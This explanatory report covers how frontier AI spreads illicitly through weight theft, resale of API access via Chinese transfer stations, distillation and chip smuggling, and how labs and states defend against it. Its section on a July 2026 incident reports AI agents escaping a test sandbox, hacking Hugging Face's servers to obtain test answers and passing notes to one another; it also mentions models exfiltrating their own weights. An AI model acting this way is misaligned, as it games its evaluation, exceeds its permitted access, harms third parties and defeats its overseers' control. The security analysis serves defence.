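# The spread of advanced AI by theft and illicit sale, and how powerful states would respond

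## What would it mean for an advanced AI to spread beyond its developer?

AI proliferation is the spread of highly capable AI models, or of the means to build and run them, beyond the organisations that developed them. Some of this spread is lawful, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download. It is unlawful when thieves copy a model's files, middlemen resell access to customers the developer has barred, a rival trains an imitation on the model's answers, or smugglers carry AI chips to buyers who may not legally have them. Governments worry mainly about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, because rivals, criminals and terrorists cannot yet get the same abilities elsewhere.

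### What a frontier model consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and when the network makes a mistake, it adjusts the weights so that the network does a little better next time. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

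Making the file is the expensive part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People in the field call this processing power compute, whether it is used to train a model or to run it afterwards. Developers also need staff who know how to choose and clean the training data, and how to refine the raw model by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Much of that know-how is in people's heads and in internal documents.

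Then there is the code, which includes the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. An architecture is tiny compared with the weights. The US research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in a study of how to protect AI models that an engineer could memorise an architecture and leave the building with it, and that far more employees need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. A frontier model's weights already ran to terabytes at the time, which made unauthorised copying easier to notice or block.

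RAND treated the weights as the thing most worth guarding because they are the product of a developer's investments in data, chips and research. It later graded their protection on a five-level scale, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. A rival who wanted to reproduce the weights legitimately would have to make those investments again, while a thief who had the weights would need only the architecture (which the structure of the weights may itself reveal) and enough compute to run the model. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and less than half a cent to have it process about 750 words. Those figures are old, and newer models often cost more to run because they work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, but building a model is still vastly more expensive than using one.

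### Holding the weights and having access

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They use the model through a chat application or an API, which lets software send requests to the model and receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Some providers also let customers adjust a model's behaviour with extra training through the API, but even then the weights stay on the provider's computers.

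This arrangement leaves the provider with a good deal of control. It can log or refuse requests, filter questions and answers, fix a flaw for every user at once, and close accounts. It cannot so easily tell who is really asking, and the illegal trade in access depends on that weakness.

Someone who holds the weights can escape the provider's controls. The provider's filters are separate programs that run on its own machines, so they do not come with the weights. The weights do include the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that a holder can remove such safeguards by training the model further on harmful examples. Nobody else sees what the holder asks the model. Nobody can recall the weights either, because neither the developer nor a website that agrees to take the model down can delete a copy on a private disk.

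An open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, is as impossible to recover as a stolen one. The main difference is that a developer who plans to publish can first test the model for dangerous abilities, remove hazardous material from the training data, or decide against release. Theft bypasses these precautions, and the stolen model may be one that its developer had judged too dangerous to publish.

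### The four illicit routes

The routes differ a great deal in what they yield.

| Route | What the taker obtains | Can the developer cut it off later? | What the taker still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or training methods | With the weights, the whole model, to run and alter in private; with the methods, a recipe for building one | No | With the weights, chips to run the model and the developer's later updates; with the methods alone, also the data and the much larger compute for training |
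| Illegal sale of access | Answers from the real model, on the provider's computers | Yes, account by account, once the provider notices | The weights, privacy from the provider, and any assurance that access will last |
| Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Training material for an imitation with some of the original's abilities | Only further questioning; the finished imitation is out of reach | The original weights, and whatever abilities the imitation failed to pick up |
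| Chip smuggling | Compute, for training models or running them | Hardly; the AI developer never controlled the chips, and their maker has little hold on them after delivery | A model, unless the buyer builds, downloads or steals one |

Theft of weights is the most serious form of spread because it gives the recipient the most and cannot be reversed. It also has the least public documentation, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Leaks are better documented. RAND counted at least one occasion, and arguably two, on which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

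A determined buyer would combine the routes, since each supplies something another lacks. Stolen weights are of little use to a group without chips, and smuggled chips are more useful to a company that has a good model to run on them. Companies can also use resold access for distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies for signals intelligence, cyber defence and federal policing, reports that the Chinese companies it names sent many of their questions through transfer stations, proxy services that resell access to foreign models and hide who is asking. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urges the US government to address distillation and access to advanced chips as linked problems.

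### Lawful spread, and the dispute over distillation

Most of the spread of AI is legal. Companies sell access to their models around the world, and chipmakers sell hardware abroad under licence. Other laboratories independently reach the same abilities with their own data and chips. Developers also publish model weights. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have become major suppliers of open-weight models, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. These releases let poorer institutions study systems they could never afford to build and adapt them, for example to languages that the large companies neglect. They also let users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

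Lawful spread also limits what a thief or illicit buyer gains. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. If that holds, someone who steals a frontier model gains about a year over a rival who waits to download a comparable open-weight one. That lead may matter enormously to a state in an arms race but less to a fraudster. The real gap may be larger, because the estimate rests on published tests and a company may keep a stronger model to itself.

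It is fairly clear whether most of the routes are illicit. Copying a company's secret files is theft, and smuggling chips breaks export controls, the rules that forbid selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a licence. People disagree about whether distillation is illicit.

Developers routinely use distillation on their own models to make small, cheap versions of large, expensive ones, and the three US agencies call the technique legitimate and useful. They condemn its use at "industrial scale" against American models by companies that break the terms of use and disguise their traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, calls distillation "adversarial" when it makes systematic use of a model's outputs or reasoning without permission. By OpenAI's account, the people behind that campaign manipulated their exchanges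 with the model until it output reasoning that the company meant to keep hidden, but they did not break encryption or compromise a database.

People disagree about whether distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is theft. One view is that it is a breach of contract, and perhaps not a bad one, because the developer keeps everything it had, the copier may well have paid for the answers, and AI companies have themselves trained freely on other people's writing. The opposing view is that the developer spent a fortune to produce those answers, while the copier saves much of that expense and typically lied about who it was to get them. American politicians have settled on calling it theft. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a committee of the House of Representatives advanced in April 2026. In a White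 House memo the same week, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities "principally based in China" of exploiting American expertise, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). China does not accept that the United States may police the matter as it likes, and has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

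Some cases fit neither view well. The agencies' list of models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, one of two models whose weights OpenAI gave away. Anyone can run it at home and question it without limit or an account, so it is hard to see what unauthorised access would consist of. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, raises another case, in which a company buys conversations that other people have had with a model. The buyer never sends the developer any questions, so the developer has no account to close. The strongest reason to call a distillation campaign illicit is its use of deception, false identities and evasion of blocks. Without those, the argument depends on whether a company may control what others learn from its product's answers, and the law and the two governments are far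 from agreement on that.

Besides its objections about property, OpenAI presents distillation as a problem of safety and national security in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). That concern would remain even if every copier paid in full, because an imitation can acquire a dangerous skill without the original's safeguards.

### Why governments care

A government that restricts the export of a missile part knows roughly what the part is for, but a general-purpose model can be used for a very wide range of tasks. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find them for an intruder, and a model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may help someone else work on a pathogen. Someone who buys the model gets all of these abilities in the same file.

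In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most sweeping case that advanced AI is a matter of national security. They compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, rather than the usual electricity or printing press, because it adds to a nation's power and could also cause mass destruction. They argue that a state with far better AI than its rivals could cripple an enemy's infrastructure, locate its hidden nuclear forces, or watch its own population so closely that no opposition could form. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain such a lead before it succeeds, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also argue that AI turns capital into labour, since many capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce. Economic strength, in their view, will therefore come to depend on the quality of a country's models and the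 number of chips it has to run them.

Terrorist groups and small pariah states worry them for a different reason. Such actors could not match a great power with a stolen model, but they might manage a single attack that they could not have carried out before. The number of chips probably matters less here, because one intrusion or weapons project might need only a few copies of a model, while an economy needs millions running.

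The evidence for these forecasts is uneven. It is strongest for hacking. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice, but the tests did not show that they would. The forecasts about strategic superweapons are still conjecture.

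Governments have begun to act before the evidence is settled. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum telling agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (GovExec, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Countries also have some common ground. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and no one can reverse a release.

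A state can try to deter the theft and illicit sale of advanced AI in two ways. Deterrence by denial means making an attempt unlikely to succeed. For example, a company can deter foreign spies by guarding its model weights so well that they expect to fail, even if nobody threatens them. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a penalty afterwards, such as sanctions, prosecution or, in the extreme case, a military strike. It depends on the victim being able to identify the thief, and on the thief believing that the victim would then act.

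## How could a model's weights be stolen?

A company that wants thieves to expect failure has to decide which thieves it is guarding against. A defence just strong enough to stop a bored teenager would not stop a foreign intelligence service. Most people who work on the problem now describe it in terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study. RAND asked more than 30 experts how someone might steal a frontier model and what it would take to stop them. The experts included security staff from leading AI companies, government specialists and people who study disloyal employees.

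### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop attacks in the corresponding class and all lower classes.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | What it requires, broadly |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products, sensible login rules, basic staff training |
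| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | The same basics applied everywhere without gaps, outside reviews, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, software that lets staff use them without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, an advanced programme against disloyal insiders, four independent layers |
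| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world except where customers use them, extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations behind them, so the same agency might make a routine attempt on one company and spend years on another. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers could each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the kind that SL5 is meant to stop. RAND is less confident about the protection that higher levels offer. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

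The study lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. A thief might exploit a flaw in the company's software, bypass its access controls, or log in with an employee's stolen password. Finding a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine may be easier. Other categories cover eavesdropping on equipment, physically entering buildings, tampering with products the company buys, and recruiting people by bribery or blackmail. One category is specific to AI and includes using a model's answers to copy it. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, though mostly to steal things other than AI models.

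This variety makes defence harder because strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. A company with nearly flawless software can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a supplier. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Chinese spies who wanted the plans of the American F-35 fighter targeted its less secure contractors, then used that access to reach others. AI companies are exposed in the same way. In May 2026 attackers tampered with an open-source software library and reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had obtained its intellectual property.

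RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do and about the danger from insiders, but disagreed much more about what states can do. They rated eight of the methods as probably out of reach for everyone except state agencies, so a company worried only about criminals may not be defending against those methods at all. RAND also thought its estimates might be too low, because the public never hears about most state operations and an agency that has already paid for its tools can reuse them cheaply.

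### A worked example: slowing the file down

A frontier model is a much larger file than most secrets, so its owner can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the network. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief who has got past every other defence and can send data out at 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a good home connection, will have the whole file in about 22 hours. If hardware at the network boundary limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days.

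*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes such a cap central to its design for SL5. The weights would be kept in sealed enclaves, and the limit would be built into hardware so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. Each company should set the exact rate based on the size of its model. A cap of 1 megabit per second would probably be too loose for the model in the example, because the theft would take about three months and a frontier model is still very valuable after that long. A cap at a tenth of that rate would stretch the theft to about two and a half years, by which time better models would probably be available for free.

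Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap only works if the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave. One megabit per second is about 20,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a research team. Spread over 100 million daily users, it comes to about 18 words each per day. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought they were incredibly useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin it. They may have had different systems in mind, since a cap that suits an internal research model would be far too low for a public chatbot.

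A cap on network traffic also leaves several other ways out:

- A terabyte fits on a drive that a person can carry in a pocket, so the building needs guards and searches as well.
- A patient thief can stay under the limit for months if nobody is watching the traffic. Storing each parameter in half a byte, at some cost in quality, would cut the 93 days to 46.
- The cap does nothing for a second copy of the weights on another network.
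- Distillation uses the model's ordinary answers, which are exactly the traffic that the cap has to let through.
- Documents that explain how to train the model are small enough to leave in seconds.

### What thieves have taken so far

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The best-known losses of weights were leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 a Mistral model also appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer that had early access. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's computers, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders, any one of whom could leak them.

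Intruders have also broken into AI companies, but they are not publicly reported to have taken weights. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, and it did not tell the FBI. Bengio and colleagues also mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

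In the case that went furthest in court, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, began founding another, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

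In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called this the first conviction anywhere on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

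Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case gives little reason to think that punishment deters this kind of theft. Prosecutors had Ding and the documents, but in an 11-day trial they could not prove that he had acted for a state.

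No state is known to have stolen closed weights, but it is hard to know how reassuring that is. A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. RAND's national security sources said that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew about. Ladish makes a similar point from leaked NSA records, noting that most of the names on the agency's target lists do not appear in public reports of hacking. If a capable agency did steal weights, outsiders would therefore probably see little sign of it, though the lack of evidence does not show that a theft has happened.

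### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Some of the best evidence about an AI company's defences came from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to see their full ability, and it ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access.

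OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with code packages, and used it to escape to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models' agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a long task on their own, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents took part, and they left notes for one another in the package software.

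OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Its monitoring tools raised an alert on 27 June, before the escape, but staff traced it to the hacking test and decided the run could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package server. They shut the server down, fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and resumed testing two days later. On 8 July the agents reached the internet by a new route. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected the two incidents the next day.

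The agents wanted test answers and were not trying to steal weights. The systems that hold OpenAI's weights may also be better protected than the part of its research network where the tests ran. Still, eleven days passed between the escape and the alert that led OpenAI to act, which gives a sense of how long an intruder might have at a leading company. In that time, a thief with a 100-megabit connection could copy out the one-terabyte model from the earlier example about 12 times. Under the 1-megabit cap, the thief would have about an eighth of it.

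The incident also suggests that more groups might be able to steal weights in future. RAND's classes of attacker differ largely in how many skilled people they can put to work, and in July a group of AI agents did work that used to need such people. They found unknown flaws, shared what they learned and combined small weaknesses to get in. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, points out that this should not have been a surprise, since expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already implied that frontier models could do it. OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents deliberately, and soon. If it is right, a gang that could once mount only an SL3-type attack might attempt something closer to SL4, at least for the parts done on computers. Agents are less help with bribing an engineer or getting into a guarded building.

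Defenders can use the same tools. Hugging Face used open-source models in its response, and OpenAI has since set its own models to search its infrastructure for flaws. Neither company has shown that these tools help defenders more than attackers. A model could also steal its own weights by copying itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries this as a kind of insider threat, and note that many of the defences against foreign states would also work against it.

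### How secure the weights are now

Companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders rely on informed guesses. Ladish put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024. In May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, estimated in the talk *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that nobody had stated this publicly.

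Anthropic has said more than most developers about which attackers it is trying to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy for a security standard called ASL-3, which is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover a state that devises a new attack specifically for Anthropic. ASL-3 is roughly RAND's SL3 with a little added. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. Bengio and colleagues report that other developers have made no public commitments about security, and cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

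Governments have only recently begun to write security rules for AI data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that no security standard existed specifically for them. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards. The draft sets out threats and gaps and proposes basic measures, according to the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

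Security standards written for ordinary office computing are hard to apply to AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that common monitoring techniques may not cope with the volume of data inside an AI data centre, and that a company loses expensive computing time whenever it shuts machines down to contain a breach. A duty engineer who suspects an intrusion but isn't sure may therefore be tempted to wait before shutting anything down.

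### What SL5 would cost, and whether anyone needs it

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. The draft standard of March 2026 aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker they have in mind as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, with years to work and up to a billion dollars to spend. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that builders could start on SL5 facilities at once with proven technology. Those facilities would only run finished models. A military analyst could tolerate their limited outside connections and hard-to-change software, but a laboratory that changes its code every day could not.

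For a laboratory, the main drawback would be slower research. Under the draft standard, no part of the research network would be connected to the internet. Staff would have to test and sign every piece of code before it ran near the weights. They would move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, as developers increasingly want to do. OpenAI reported a smaller slowdown after the Hugging Face incident, when it tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity".

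Estimates of the financial cost are rarer and rougher. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said he had no well-calibrated figure. If he is roughly right, a company that paid for SL5 would fall behind competitors that did not. He concluded that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3 or perhaps SL4, but that SL5 would need government involvement. Some of what SL5 requires is hard for a company to get however much it spends. Current AI chips lack some of the protections the standard calls for, and chipmakers take years to add them. A private employer may also be unable to vet its staff as thoroughly as a government does, and the standard leaves open whether private vetting could ever be enough.

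People in the field disagree about whether the effort is worthwhile. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including states. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder the top state operations. Neither group would therefore spend the money on stronger protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls protecting weights against the strongest adversaries one of its hardest problems, while Ladish considers it quite solvable because it needs no new fundamental science.

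The claim that SL3 is enough looks the weakest of these after the July incident, in which agents with no inside help got through the defences of two technology companies. The claim that nothing can stop a determined state is harder to rebut, but it doesn't show that defences are useless. Even the most capable states can run only a few top-priority operations at a time. A defence that forces a state to use one of them on a single model makes the theft much harder, and may persuade the state to steal something else.

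How much security a model needs also depends on the model. It would be odd to spend a third of a company's budget guarding a model that anyone will be able to match with a free download within a year. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider a company that is close to automating AI research. A thief could use that company's model to build the next one.

### Why the methods may matter as much as the weights

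Stolen training methods can help a thief build many models, whereas stolen weights provide only one, which immediately starts to become outdated. These methods include the company's techniques for preparing data, the code that keeps thousands of chips working together, and records of failed experiments. Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so they are especially valuable to a country that has skilled researchers but is short of chips. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list research and software, along with the weights, among the assets that SL5 should protect.

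Methods are much harder to guard, because people can leave with them in their heads, as they can with an architecture. A bandwidth cap does not help, because the 2,000 pages that Ding took would come to about six megabytes as plain text and would pass through the 1-megabit cap in under a minute. Software can let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them, but researchers have to understand a training method to improve it. A company could give each researcher only part of the knowledge, as weapons programmes do, but its researchers would then make slower progress and might well leave for a competitor with fewer rules.

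Much of this knowledge also spreads legally, which limits what theft adds. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a new employer expects to benefit from their experience, so rivals will learn some of the methods anyway. A company can sue over a stolen document, but it would struggle to prove that a former employee had taken an idea rather than become good at the work. Written methods can also be less useful than expected without people who know how to apply them and chips to train on. A state with plenty of chips and engineers might prefer the methods, while a group that wants to use a dangerous capability soon would need the weights.

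### Unreleased models as targets

A thief who gets inside a leading AI company may find a more capable model than the one its customers use. The research model that did most of the hacking in July was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

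That would make theft more attractive, since the thief would gain a longer lead over the best open-weight models. The other illicit routes also mostly don't work for a model that never leaves the company, because it has no accounts to resell and answers no questions from customers. Outsiders were able to use Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos without authorisation because some other outsiders had legitimate access to it. A rival who wants a model that is kept inside the company has to steal the weights, or the methods that produced them.

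An unreleased model should also be easier to protect. It does not have to serve millions of people, so its owner can keep it on a closed network with a very tight cap. But companies want such models for research, which requires data, software and machines to run experiments on. OpenAI's research model had no customers and no direct connection to the internet, but it needed to install software packages, and its agents escaped through the server that supplied them.

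## How is access to restricted models sold illegally?

People can often buy access to a frontier model from someone else when its developer will not sell it to them. The largest known market is in China, where Anthropic does not offer its Claude models and OpenAI does not support direct use of its API. Many Chinese programmers prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code, and they get access through resellers known as transfer stations.

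How illegal this trade is depends on how the seller operates. Reselling access breaches a contract, the provider's terms of use. Chinese rules also require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but most transfer stations skip these steps and usually go unpunished if they stay small. A seller who stocks up on accounts opened with stolen credit cards is committing an ordinary crime.

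### How a transfer station works

The fullest account of the business is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian drew on informal conversations, developers' public discussions and desk research. She describes a supply chain in which most participants never deal with each other directly.

Merchants at the top of the supply chain register or buy Claude accounts in bulk. Other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers to receive the text messages that confirm a new account, or payment cards that work abroad. Some take apart Anthropic's software to learn how it detects abuse. The transfer station pools the accounts behind a server outside China. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and change one setting so their software sends requests to that server. The station forwards each request from one of its accounts and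 returns the answer, so Anthropic sees the station's address, not the customer's. The customers are students, professors, hobbyists, companies, and smaller resellers who repackage the access on shopping sites.

Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so it keeps working when any one part is lost. If Anthropic closes an account, the station takes another from its pool. If a station goes out of business, the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want them.

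Stations usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14% of the official price. Qian puts the usual range at 10 to 30%.

Nobody has published a reliable count of customers or revenue, but the network-monitoring company Team Cymru has counted relay servers. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning and later raised its count to more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). Most ran free software from a single developer, so setting one up takes little skill, and some may serve only a few friends. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

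Team Cymru also measured traffic from 17 relays that connected directly to Anthropic. The relays sent about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4. The researchers could not read the traffic, so they could not tell whether anyone was using the relays for distillation. The figures fit ordinary programming at least as well as distillation, because coding assistants resend long stretches of code with each request.

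### Where the money comes from

Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals", because a station can earn money from the same customer in three ways. It can resell cheap accounts at a markup, deliver less than the customer paid for, and save the customer's conversations to sell.

Qian describes several ways to get cheap accounts:

- registering many accounts to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives each one
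- buying other people's unused allowances
- reselling access bought at a corporate or educational discount
- dividing a $200 monthly subscription among several customers, since the flat fee covers far more use than $200 would buy through the API

Accounts bought with stolen cards cost sellers almost nothing, but she could not establish what share of the supply these accounts make up.

The evidence for this first source of income is good, partly because some sellers explain it to their customers. In July 2026, Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined a small service called Poison Claude. The service's operators said openly that they pooled accounts holding promotional credit from Amazon's cloud business and charged 5 to 15% of the official price. A seller charging 10% takes in $10 from an account with $100 of free credit, and makes a profit if opening the account costs less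 than that.

A station can also cheat its customers by sending a request for an expensive Claude model to a cheaper model and relabeling the answer, or by billing for more tokens than the customer used. Some of the extra billing may be accidental, because providers give a large discount on text they have recently processed for the same account, and a station that keeps switching accounts loses it. Customers complain that answers seem "dumbed-down", but cheating is hard for them to prove.

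A station's operator can also log every prompt and answer, since they all pass through the station's server. A programmer's sessions with Claude contain real problems, attempts at solving them and corrections, which makes them good material for training another model to imitate Claude. They may also contain passwords or business secrets.

It is unclear whether operators systematically sell these logs, and Qian contradicts herself about it. She writes that the practice "remains unverified", but later that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". Her evidence supports only the first statement. Several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from the logs. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin also circulate on Hugging Face, though anyone with an account could have produced them. Qian argues that a station needs income from logs to charge as little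 as 5 or 10% of the official price. Poison Claude charged that little and attributed its prices to free credit alone, so a low price is weak evidence that a station sells logs.

Firmer evidence that some cheap middlemen read what their customers send comes from a different market. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique links and passwords, then watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes sellers on an AI marketplace who offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. One of them, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them. These sellers were individuals, and their conduct does not establish that there is an organised trade in transfer-station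 logs.

### What buyers actually get

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of resold access. The team, mostly from Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, searched the code behind published research for unofficial API addresses. They found 17 unofficial services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. The team tested only three of the services, between September and December 2025, though Qian describes the study as an audit of all 17.

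The researchers bought access from each of the three sellers to eight models made by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for 24 combinations of seller and model. They asked the official and resold versions the same questions, with the same settings, and averaged the results of three runs. They did not test Claude.

In the audit's most quoted result, the official version of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions right, while the resold versions got about 37%. The researchers also used a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model from how it answers a fixed set of questions, and all three resold versions matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money, whereas Qian cites the low scores as evidence that sellers swap in weaker models.

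That gap was also the largest in the study. On tests of mathematics and science, one seller averaged only 2.64 percentage points below the official models, and the other two averaged 6.46 and 9.81 points below. A seller's price did not predict how well its models performed.

Fingerprinting did find signs of substitution elsewhere. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the resold model matched a different model from the one advertised. For instance, the model that two of the three sellers offered as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model.

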